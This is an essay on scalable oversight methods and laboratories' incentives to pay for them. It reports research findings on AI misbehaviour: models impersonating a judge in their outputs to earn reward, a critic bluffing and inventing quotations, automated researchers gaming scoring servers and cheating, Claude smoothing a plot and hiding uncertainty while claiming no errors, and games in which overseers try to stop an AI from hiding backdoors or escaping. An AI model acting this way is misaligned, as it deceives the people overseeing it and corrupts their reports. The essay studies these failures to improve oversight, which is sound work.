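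A laboratory can also train the model that does the work to make its answers easier to check. Leike described an OpenAI experiment with grade-school maths problems in which one model tried to solve each problem correctly and convince a small "verifier" model that it had. Another tried to convince the verifier of a wrong solution, and the verifier learned to tell them apart. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per problem judged the solutions more accurately and more quickly. When OpenAI trained a model only to be correct, people became worse at judging its solutions. However, the model trained to give checkable solutions solved far fewer problems than it could have. A laboratory that used this method would make its product easier for customers to check but less capable, at least until someone improved the method. Leike suggested letting the model solve the problem privately before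 writing a readable solution, but OpenAI had not tried this.

### Debate before a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a method of oversight in 2018. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. The verdict can guide a decision or serve as a reward in training. They hoped that a false claim would be hard to defend against an equally capable opponent that could win by exposing it. In early experiments, debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see, and gave weak or mixed results when the judge could see everything.

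The best recent test with people is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which reports five experiments with 507 participants. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single model argued for one of the two answers and the participant could question it, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3 percent before, 48.8 percent after).

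The improvement is real, but people who had read a debate still chose the wrong statement more than 40 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Combining several people's answers by weighted vote worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase was not statistically significant. AI judges gained less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that drop could be due to chance.

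A company that asks one AI for advice and then questions it is in the same position as a judge with a single adviser. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which such judges agreed with their adviser more often when it was a stronger model. The adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so stronger advisers made the judges less accurate.

To get better models, and not only better verdicts, a laboratory has to train on the debates. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues did this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), using competition-style maths problems and a weaker model as judge. In the ordinary version, a model called Alice submitted a solution and earned a reward if the judge approved it. In the debate version, a second copy of the model, called Bob, wrote a critique of the solution and earned a reward if the judge rejected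 it. The researchers had the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

Without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or Bob, and about 90 percent of her solutions contained them by 30 percent of the way through training. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without him and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between training with an AI judge alone and training with an answer key. Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak, because a laboratory without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

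Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials with no length limit, he won almost every debate by writing long critiques, so the researchers capped them at 150 words. They expect critics to manipulate the judge unless something restrains them. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and bluffed, although letting Alice reply offset some of the damage. All of these results come from maths, where the correctness of a step doesn't depend on who checks it. The researchers warn that plausible arguments may be much harder to tell from sound ones on questions that call for judgment.

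Weak judges may do better when the models cooperate than when they compete. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judges were on average 6.3 percent more accurate when two models worked through their disagreements together than when they debated, but stronger judges did slightly better with debate. Neither format can expose an error that both models believe, which is a particular risk when they are copies of one model.

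### Splitting a task into checkable parts

A claim that is too large to check may depend on smaller claims that a person can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, an author and a reviewer, arguing over a change of thousands of lines to a program. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for one input. The author traces the calculation, and the reviewer disputes a step that relies on a library of ready-made code. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The dispute now depends on the version number, which a person can look up without understanding the program.

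The method fails when a dishonest model splits an easy question into parts that nobody can check. Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020, after it arose unplanned in experiments. Suppose a model supports a forecast with a 100-step argument in which one step is false, and no one can tell which. Its opponent may know the forecast is wrong but has to name the false step to win, and a random guess would be right one time in a hundred.

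Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. The opponent, now called the estimator, gives each step a probability of being true. The other model, the prover, must pick a step and claim its probability is too high or too low. If the prover cannot find a probability that is clearly wrong, the estimator wins. In the example, the estimator could give every step a 99 percent probability. If all 100 steps must be true for the forecast to hold and their errors are independent, the forecast has only about a 37 percent chance of being right, so the judge should not accept it.

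This rule also rejects some correct arguments. If all 100 steps were true, the estimator could still give each one 99 percent, and the prover would gain almost nothing by disputing any single figure. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only "stable" arguments, whose conclusions do not depend on small changes in these probabilities. A program with many overlapping tests can meet this condition because no single test matters much, but a strategy in which each step depends on the one before may not. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) continues the theoretical work on stability. The results for prover-estimator debate are theorems that have not yet been tested in experiments. The first version had an error in its main theorem, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected.

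### Overseers for the overseers

If a critic's work is too hard to check, the supervisor needs another assistant to check the critic. For example, a critic might prove that a program has a bug by writing a test so complicated that people need another model to find mistakes in it. Leike pictures this as a series of levels. On level one, people evaluate the AI's work unaided. On level two, they need an assistant, which they trained on tasks from level one. On level three, they need an assistant whose work is at level two, and so on.

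Leike says the difficulty is knowing when to trust the assistant. A model might also recognise that a task is too hard for its supervisors to check, and then do whatever it likes.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how well such a chain works. They had models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to get something past the other, and rated the players with the Elo system from chess. In chess, a player rated 400 points below the opponent can expect to score about 9 percent of the available points. They then calculated how often a chain of overseers would succeed if the model at the top were 400 points stronger than the overseer at the bottom, assuming the best number of steps in between.

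| Game | What the overseer does | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges which side is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Works out which player is lying about their role | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spots hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stops an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The rates fall further when the system at the top is stronger. These are simplified games, and the ratings of general ability come from users' votes on Chatbot Arena, which partly measure how well a model pleases people. The exact percentages are therefore of little use for predicting results at a real laboratory. But the difficulty extends beyond these games, because every step in the chain has to succeed. Ten independent steps that each succeed 95 percent of the time will all succeed only about 60 percent of the time.

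### Training on easy tasks or with weak teachers

In the last of the main approaches, the laboratory trains a model only on tasks that people can judge and hopes that it behaves as well on those they cannot. The risk is that the model learns to give the answer a rater would call correct rather than the correct answer. On the easy tasks used in training, these are the same answer, so the difference would appear only on tasks that people cannot judge.

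In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied a version of this called weak-to-strong generalisation, with a small model in the role of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a larger model on those labels. The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{student's accuracy if trained on correct labels} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}.$$

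If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student scores 70, and the student would have scored 80 with correct labels, the PGR is 0.5.

The larger models clearly outperformed the smaller models that taught them on a range of language tasks, but only barely at predicting which answers people would prefer, which is the reward model's job in RLHF. Leike took this as some evidence that RLHF will not scale, because human raters will eventually be weak teachers too. He added that this is an argument by analogy, since people differ from small models.

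Results can also fail to carry over from one experiment to the next. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent seven days on the same kind of problem with small open models and reached a PGR of 0.23. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on it, largely unsupervised and with access to a server that scored their attempts. They reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But they also gamed the score in ways Anthropic had not anticipated, and The Decoder reports in its headline that the results "vanished in production". Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck in such research is now designing good tests.

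### Testing with answers that the judge does not know

Nearly all of these experiments depend on someone knowing the right answer. Ajeya Cotra proposed the standard design, known as sandwiching, in 2021. The model is more capable than the non-experts who supervise it but less capable than experts. For example, people without medical training might use an AI assistant to answer medical questions, and doctors would then mark the answers. If the non-experts come close to the doctors' accuracy, the oversight method has worked on those questions. Other experiments replace the experts with an answer key, as Kenton and colleagues did, or test a program by running it.

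Leike objects that both kinds of test are "not going to scale", because the supply of better experts runs out and many questions have no outcome that anyone could safely or quickly observe. He prefers to plant flaws. The experimenter takes a real answer and makes it worse in a known way, so no one has to know whether the original was right. Evaluators see either the original or the altered version, with or without the help of the oversight method, and try to find the flaw.

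This design's weakness is that planted flaws may not resemble natural ones. A member of Leike's audience suggested that evaluators might detect signs of tampering instead of the flaw itself, and Leike agreed this was a good point. He also acknowledged that flaws planted by people can be too easy to find, which had made the results of an OpenAI study of AI-written summaries harder to interpret.

Whichever design a laboratory uses, it measures its oversight on questions with known answers or known flaws, but customers with superhuman tasks need oversight on questions where neither is known. A company that buys a fifteen-year strategy can learn that the laboratory's critics caught, say, 80 percent of planted errors in business documents, but not what share of the errors in its own report they caught, because that would require knowing the errors. In the earlier example of the strategy-report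 seller, a buyer would pay extra for oversight if he could see that the seller had carried it out. That is not enough if the oversight may be ineffective, because a buyer can watch a laboratory run ten critics over his report and still not know whether they missed a crucial assumption.

A laboratory could reply that it can advertise its results on such tests, just as it advertises scores in mathematics and coding. Carmakers use crash tests to sell safety, although no customer will have exactly the same crash. A buyer choosing between two laboratories only needs the test to rank them correctly, not to tell him the error rate on his own report. He could even run a small test himself by planting ten errors in an old report and counting how many each laboratory's system finds. If buyers did this, better oversight would bring in revenue even if no buyer ever found an error in a report he had paid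 for.

This reply weakens the claim that buyers won't pay for oversight whose results they cannot see. It is convincing for tasks close to the tested ones, but less so for tasks further away. Crash tests are useful because engineers can compare them with real accidents, but on the hardest questions nobody can identify the real failures to compare with test results. A laboratory that competes on finding planted errors will also get good at finding the kinds of errors people plant, as OpenAI's critic did in training. The ranking may still hold on harder tasks, and researchers can partly test this by checking whether results with very weak judges predict results with stronger ones. So far, laboratories may have had little to advertise. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols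 in production, although laboratories do not publish everything they do.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

All of these methods use one AI to help check another. They work badly if the two make the same mistakes, because the second AI's agreement raises confidence even when it adds no information.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information a panel of AI judges adds. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. If $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ the average correlation between their errors, the panel is worth this many independent votes:

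$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge and about 94 percent expected from nine independent judges. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. Adding more models barely helps, because at this correlation no panel can exceed the equivalent of about 2.6 independent votes.

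Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since answers were judged against majority opinion. But Kohli found similar figures on three other datasets, and studies of questions with definite answers have had similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

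Shared errors also distort the scores that models give each other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A large Qwen model from Alibaba judged a small Qwen model right 71 percent of the time and a more accurate model from Meta right 67 percent of the time. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. A second report from a rival laboratory may therefore become a weaker check over time.

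Correlated errors can also make a planted-flaw test misleading. Suppose 10 of every 100 strategy reports contain a serious error, and the laboratory's checker finds 80 percent of planted flaws. If it is equally good at finding the worker's own errors, only two bad reports reach customers. But if the checker learned from the same data as the worker and misses 80 percent of the worker's errors, eight do. The test score is the same in both cases because the test includes only flaws that whoever planted them already recognized.

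A checker is independent only if its misses are unrelated to the worker's mistakes. Using a different brand or type of model doesn't ensure this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different kind of AI judge tended to be wrong in the same places. Averaging the verdicts doesn't remove these shared errors, because it cancels only the errors that differ from judge to judge, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains.

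Models trained on different data, or in different ways, might be more independent, and a laboratory can measure how much their errors overlap on questions with known answers. Developers have some incentive to find such models, since Goel and colleagues found that a student model gained more from a weak teacher whose knowledge differed from its own. Checks that do not rely on a model's opinion are safer still. Compilers, proof checkers such as Lean, and experiments do not share a language model's assumptions about the world. A compiler cannot check a strategy report, but the company could collect evidence that neither model has seen, for instance by surveying the customers whose demand the report assumes.

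## Why laboratories may want better oversight for themselves

A laboratory may have good reason to pay for better oversight even if its customers never notice the difference. It trains its models on judgments of their work, so better judgments should produce better models. It also uses those models in its own research, where it bears the consequences of their mistakes. If these motives are strong enough, laboratories will develop scalable oversight without help from governments or charities, and the argument's conclusion will be false even if all its premises about buyers are true.

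### A better judge makes a better model

When a laboratory trains a model on raters' approval, the model keeps the errors that the raters miss. A commenter on Greenblatt's Redwood Research post about AI agents that oversell their work argued that such training also encourages shortcuts, because looking successful usually takes less effort than succeeding. If the raters cannot tell the difference, the laboratory pays to train a model that is good at looking successful.

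The invented strategy reports from the discussion of RLHF can show how much a better judge might be worth. In that example, unaided raters preferred a report with a hidden error to a sound one 60 percent of the time. Suppose AI critics help the raters find some of these errors, so that they prefer the sound report 75 percent of the time, and nothing else changes.

| Training | Sound reports with unaided raters | Sound reports with aided raters |
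|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Mild | 70.4% | 88.5% |
| Stronger | 63.8% | 96.8% |
| Strongest | 44.1% | 99.7% |

The aided raters still choose the wrong report one time in four, but training amplifies their modest preference for sound reports just as it amplified the preference for reports with hidden errors. A laboratory with aided raters could therefore keep training after one with unaided raters would have to stop, and get more from its computing power. The example optimistically assumes that the critics help equally with every hidden error. If they never helped with one kind, strong training would still make that kind more common.

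A company that never learns whether its fifteen-year strategy was sound will pay the same to a laboratory whose reports are 44 percent sound as to one whose reports are 99.7 percent sound. The training argument is therefore strongest where customers do learn the truth, but only after the rater has to decide. Another commenter on the Redwood Research post argued that much "hard to check" work is only hard to check at first. A strategic memo may be impossible to evaluate on the day the AI writes it but much easier to evaluate six months later. Laboratories already get some of this delayed evidence from complaints and follow-up questions, and the commenter suggested collecting more by having the AI offer to check back in six weeks.

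### Krueger's case that oversight is capabilities research

The AI researcher David Krueger argues in *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research* that scalable oversight looks "mostly like capabilities research", meaning work that makes AI able to do more. He says people often justify it with the example of an AI chief executive, whose decisions would be too complex for people to judge. Krueger thinks developers shouldn't try to build one. He would prefer them to make AI reliable at simpler tasks that people can judge unaided or with conventional tools, and to seek broad agreement against going further. On this view, a method for supervising an AI chief executive mainly helps someone build a product that wouldn't work without it.

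Krueger does see a use for scalable oversight on the simpler tasks. Developers could have people judge a system with and without AI assistance, and release it only if they find it safe both times. He is wary of the claim that safety researchers may as well do the work because someone else will, since one person's choice can sometimes shift what a whole field considers acceptable. In a later addition to the post, he wrote that his main objection was that the reasoning is circular. Developers argue that a system is safe because the assistant that helped check it was safe, but nobody has yet shown how to build the first safe assistant.

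A commenter on *Quick thoughts* argued that as models improve, capabilities researchers will have strong incentives to find ways of training them beyond human level, and that it would be unreasonable for "profit maximizers" not to make this a top priority once it becomes tractable. The commenter thought safety researchers should leave the general problem to capabilities researchers and study only supervision that bears on human values, such as judging people's wellbeing.

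This directly contradicts the claim that laboratories will underprovide oversight, but only if the problem has become tractable. A company may wait until a method nearly works before investing in it, so someone else might still have to pay for the early research. Krueger's argument is also partly about what people *should* build. Someone who wants AI chief executives could agree with his description of the research and fund it for that reason.

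Laboratories can also train on results they can measure, such as sales, clicks or passed tests, instead of improving their judgment. Another commenter on Krueger's post thought this was the danger in giving up on scalable oversight. Laboratories would keep making smarter models but could train them only on feedback from the world, and the models would become very good at manipulating whatever the laboratory observed. The commenter wanted more oversight research, but in this scenario a laboratory could make a profitable product without that research.

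### Code reviewers built for the laboratories' own engineers

In programming, laboratories have already built and sold automated judges. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe one that OpenAI developed with the team behind Codex, its coding product. They explain that coding systems soon produce more code than people can review thoroughly, and that OpenAI cannot assume the code is correct or the system trustworthy. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) presented the reviewer as scalable oversight in practice. It examined every pull request inside OpenAI, and developers reacted positively more than 80 percent of the time. OpenAI also offered the reviewer as a product, and according to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), it reviewed more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside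 the company.

Anthropic had a similar reason to build its own. Its engineers were each producing three times as much code as a year earlier, and review had become a bottleneck, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. Customers reported the same problem every week. After Anthropic began running several AI agents over nearly every pull request, the share that received substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent. A person still decides whether to approve each change. Anthropic then offered the system to business customers as a more thorough, more expensive alternative to its existing tool.

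These products are good evidence against the claim that laboratories gain nothing from oversight. Both companies needed oversight themselves and found customers for it. But their measures of success favour some kinds of oversight over others. ZenML reports that OpenAI trained its reviewer to favour precision (the share of reported problems that are real) over recall (the share of real problems that the reviewer reports), to avoid false alarms and keep developers' trust.

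Suppose a set of changes contains 100 serious bugs. One reviewer reports 40 of them along with 2 false alarms, and another reports 80 along with 60 false alarms. The first has a precision of 95 percent and the second only 57 percent, so developers may well prefer the first, although it misses 60 bugs and the second misses 20. Their preference could be sensible, because people stop reading reports from a tool that is often wrong. But developers see every false alarm and don't see the bugs the reviewer missed.

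The published figures have the same limitation. OpenAI's developers changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments, and Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1 percent of findings as incorrect, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says 'code review has become a bottleneck'*. Neither figure measures how many bugs the reviewers missed.

Most of this demand also comes from the volume of code, not from code that people could never understand. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* likewise says that AI help is useful for reviewing the behaviour of current models because the records are long and complex, but that people can still understand what the models are doing by reading them. A reviewer that saves engineers time may be a first step towards judging work they could not judge at all, but a laboratory can profit from the time saved without attempting to judge such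 work.

### When the laboratory is its own customer

A laboratory that relies on its model's work bears the harm of an error directly. In the earlier strategy-report example, $40,000 of oversight per report earned the seller $4,000 in renewals when customers detected 5 percent of errors. If the laboratory used the report itself, and an error harmed it as much as it would the buyer, the oversight would be worth $120,000. The laboratory would then pay for oversight under the buyer's condition, $(e_0-e_1)H > c$, which does not depend on the probability of detection.

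Customers would benefit automatically if the laboratory used better oversight in training, since they buy access to the same model the laboratory uses. They might not benefit if the laboratory only used the oversight to check finished work. Each check costs money, so the laboratory could spend $40,000 checking each report for its own managers and sell customers unchecked ones.

Users who depend on the result and know the subject find errors that an ordinary customer would miss. A commenter on the Redwood Research post quoted Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who had used Claude to write a theoretical physics paper. Schwartz found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the underlying mistakes. Eventually Claude reported no more errors when he asked it to check its work, but he then discovered that it had left some of the uncertainty out of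 a plot and smoothed the curve. He concluded that he would have to check every step himself. A laboratory with hundreds of researchers in that position has a strong reason to want a better way to check.

### A research project without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an expert hands a whole research question to an AI. They obtained the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The second was about how to detect when new data differ from the data a certain kind of model expects. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the findings.

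For each question, Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of access to Anthropic's models, additional computing power for experiments, and web access. Researchers from the original teams then graded the resulting paper as they would a conference submission, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The paper on personas received a 2 and the other a 1. Twelve collaborators had predicted the outcome, and their median estimate was a 30 percent chance of at least a weak accept.

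The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without help. Their initial hypotheses resembled the researchers' own early ideas, but the agents dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests and wrote up negative results. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work and too hastily concluded that no such signal could. Both agents stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the money in just over two days and produced a paper with many of the same faults.

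AI reviewers found many of the faults that the experts later found in the agents' papers. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents needed to start again, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that judging research may be easier for current AI than producing it, and that a reliable AI judge could drive rapid progress if a laboratory used it as a reward in training. But they cannot tell whether these reviewers were reliable, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

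These results support the claim that laboratories have something to gain from better judges. Bad research is useless to the people who commissioned it, and in this study they recognised that it was bad. But the graders had spent months on the same questions, and a laboratory that delegates a *new* question has nobody with that experience. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. This probably didn't decide the outcome, because the faults were plain, but that also means the study provides little evidence about whether experts would notice an error in a paper that looked good. The study also covered only two projects, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control.

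### Ten research problems with a score

The same model did much better when it could measure its progress. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train faults out of small open models. They chose ten faults that already had public tests, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Five instances of the model worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours, training each method they tried for about 30 minutes on one chip.

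For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}.$$

If training raised a model's accuracy from 60 to 80 percent, the method closed half the gap to 100 percent. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if even one test showed no improvement. They rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

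An AI researcher could still have found a way to pass the tests without fixing the fault, so Chen and colleagues kept one test per fault hidden. For all ten faults, the model trained with the highest-scoring method did better on the hidden test than the untrained model. In audits where another AI tried to provoke the fault in conversation, the selected methods also reduced it in almost every case. The gains on the hidden tests carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the AI researchers worked towards only one test, the improvement did not generalise, so a laboratory needs several different tests of the same fault to get a useful result.

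For comparison, 28 human researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the ten faults. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the AI, which could learn from each attempt and keep the best of roughly 150, while the people could not revise their ideas, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest. They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmitting an unchanged model to get a lucky score, but none of the methods they reported came from cheating.

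Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After training on only about 2,400 examples, this version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Sonnet 5 had been working towards a high score on this audit, so the scores do not show that the two models were similarly well behaved in general.

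The contrast with the rejected papers is imperfect evidence, because Chen's agents made many short attempts at a narrow goal while Kirgis's had to plan a project and write it up. Still, it suggests why a laboratory that wants to automate research would want ways to score work that currently can't be scored. Chen and colleagues chose their problems because tests existed, and they name scalable oversight itself as an example of research that is too hard to supervise this way.

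### How much would automating AI research solve by default?

In a Redwood Research post, Greenblatt considers whether laboratories will improve AI's hard-to-check work because they want AI to do their research. Overselling and sloppiness also hinder capabilities research, so he expects laboratories to address these problems to a significant extent before they can fully automate that research. Whether this also helps safety research depends on how they do it, and he describes four possibilities.

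| How laboratories get AI to do their research | Effect on safety research that is hard to check |
|---|---|
| Collect good training data for capabilities tasks that are fairly easy to verify | Possibly little |
| Concentrate on research with easily measured results | None |
| Develop methods like scalable oversight for tasks where people mostly agree on the answer | Helps with part of it, but far from enough to leave it to AI |
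| Rely on general methods that carry good behaviour over from easy tasks to hard ones | Probably solves most or all of it, unless the AI is scheming |

Greenblatt concludes that commercial incentives "don't solve the problem but might help a bunch". He thinks safety will eventually require AI to work alone on very confusing conceptual questions, such as how to align systems far more capable than people, and that companies have no strong commercial incentive to work towards this. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described AI research as "pretty verifiable" and said companies were trying hard to make their models good at it. That makes the first two rows of the table plausible, and neither requires a laboratory to solve the harder conceptual problem.

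Carlsmith points out that a laboratory can ask an AI for a new model architecture and then check whether it makes training more efficient, and he does not see why evaluating an AI's suggestions for alignment should necessarily be much harder. He also expects strong economic incentives to automate expert work in other sciences. If that work is as hard to judge as alignment research, commercial demand for better oversight would extend further than Greenblatt's table suggests.

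A laboratory employee commenting on the Redwood Research post argued that the AI safety community puts too much effort into scheming and too little into scalable oversight. The employee wrote that current models had not shown the strategic deception many people had feared, so the more pressing risk was that models would be bad at work that is hard to evaluate, such as alignment research. The employee also wanted more effort to automate alignment research directly.

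Greenblatt agreed that, at least until recently, the community was putting too little effort into making AI better at conceptual work that is extremely hard to check. But he thought it was also neglecting ways to control AI that might be scheming. He guessed that about a third of the risk came from AI that schemes before it has made human researchers obsolete, and two thirds from later on. He would still put about 1.5 times as much effort into the earlier problem, because the later one is harder to work on without simply advancing capabilities.

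The employee replied that there was plenty to try, such as building practice tasks for AI alignment researchers, but conceded that this work "blends into generic capabilities work". Greenblatt doubted that the practice tasks would help directly. Another participant pointed out that once models regularly do better research than people, people will no longer be able to tell how good the results are or whether a model is doing its best.

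They were arguing about how safety researchers should spend their time, and their guesses don't measure what laboratories will pay for. But they agree on the overlap with commercial work, which makes it harder to tell what a donor's money would add. Greenblatt advises leaving the everyday faults in software engineering alone and working on the cases that are hardest to check. He also thinks it is promising to push companies to shift some effort from raw capability to reducing sloppiness, since they may not do so even when it is in their commercial interest.

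### Shared blind spots and rising scores

Laboratory staff who use their own AI have more expertise than most buyers and can often check its output by running an experiment. If the AI recommends a training method that doesn't work, the laboratory may find out when its next model performs worse than expected. The laboratory therefore has a reason to improve oversight and a way to tell whether the improvement helped.

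A laboratory has less incentive to pay for oversight if it underestimates how many errors it has. In the example where oversight was worth $120,000, 10 percent of reports were wrong and oversight would have removed four fifths of the errors. Suppose the staff notice only a fifth of the bad reports and blame the harm from the rest on something else. They would believe that 2 percent of reports are wrong and expect the same oversight to cut the rate to 0.4 percent. That reduction would be worth only $24,000, so they would decline to pay $40,000 for the oversight.

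Bowkis and colleagues warn that in alignment research, such missed errors could leave a laboratory confident that its next model is safe when it isn't. Reviewing the work with another AI may not help enough. According to Trębacz, OpenAI's code reviewer is part of the same Codex model that writes the code, so the two may well make the same mistakes. She also warns that developers may rely on the reviewer too much and that models may learn to game its checks. Greenblatt noticed something similar at Redwood Research, where AI reviewers seemed to judge a project less well if the agents running it had already used AI reviews to guide their work.

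Laboratories may also lose interest in better oversight once their scores improve. Greenblatt suspects that they train towards the limited measures of alignment they have and then report the better scores, while behaviour on the hardest tasks may not have improved as much. The research by Chen and colleagues could increase this risk by making measured faults quick to fix. If 60 hours of an AI's time brings a model's audit results close to those of the released version, a manager may see little reason to fund much slower research into faults that the audit does not cover. Chen and colleagues warn that an automated researcher has nothing to work towards when a fault is too new or too rare to have a test, and that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback is harder to get.

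Laboratories' own needs give them good reason to pay for oversight of code, experiments with measurable results, and work whose faults appear within months. Some of the methods will also work on harder tasks. But laboratories have much less reason to pay for checking conclusions that no experiment will contradict in time, such as a prediction that a model will remain safe when it becomes far more capable. A laboratory would want that prediction to be right, but its staff could share the AI's mistake, and much of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

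## When better oversight is a public good and when it is a trade secret

A laboratory that develops a better way to check AI work can publish the method or keep it secret. If it publishes the method, its rivals can use it without paying to develop it. If it keeps the method secret, the rivals' customers continue to receive errors that the laboratory knows how to catch. The argument's fourth premise, that no single laboratory earns enough from oversight to cover the cost, fits a published method much better than a secret one.

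### Three market failures

The argument tends to merge three reasons why a market might supply too little oversight. One is that buyers cannot judge quality. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) compares AI to aviation software, whose safety consumers cannot evaluate directly. The argument's first three premises depend on this ignorance. The remedy is to give buyers something they can judge, such as an audit or a guarantee.

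Another failure is harm to people outside the sale, which even a well-informed buyer may not pay to prevent. The first three premises don't depend on this failure, but it affects the conclusion because it raises the amount of oversight worth having. The remedy is to make whoever causes the harm pay for it, or to forbid the conduct.

The last is that other companies can copy knowledge, and only the fourth premise depends on this. The remedies are outside funding, joint research, or a legal right to charge people who use the knowledge.

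Any one of these failures can occur without the others. Even if customers could see every error, a laboratory would still hesitate to pay for research that its rivals could copy. If there were only one laboratory, copying would not be a problem, but customers still could not see its errors. The failures also need different remedies. Certification can help a company choose a reliable supplier of strategy reports, but it doesn't fund basic research. A grant can fund that research, but it won't help the company tell which supplier uses the results.

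### Arrow on why firms invest too little in knowledge

Economists call a good *non-rival* if one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else, and *non-excludable* if its owner has no practical way to stop others from using it. A public good has both properties. A computer chip has neither, since two laboratories can't both use all of it at once and its owner can lock it in a building. A published oversight method is a public good because any number of laboratories can use it and there is no practical way to stop them.

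Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, applied closely related ideas to research, which he called indivisibility and inappropriability. He gave three reasons to expect private firms to invest too little in it:

- Research is risky, and firms can't fully insure against failure, because an inventor with such insurance would have less reason to succeed.
- Inventors capture only part of the value of what they discover.
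- Knowledge costs the same to produce however many people use it, so any price above the cost of passing it on shuts out some people who would benefit.

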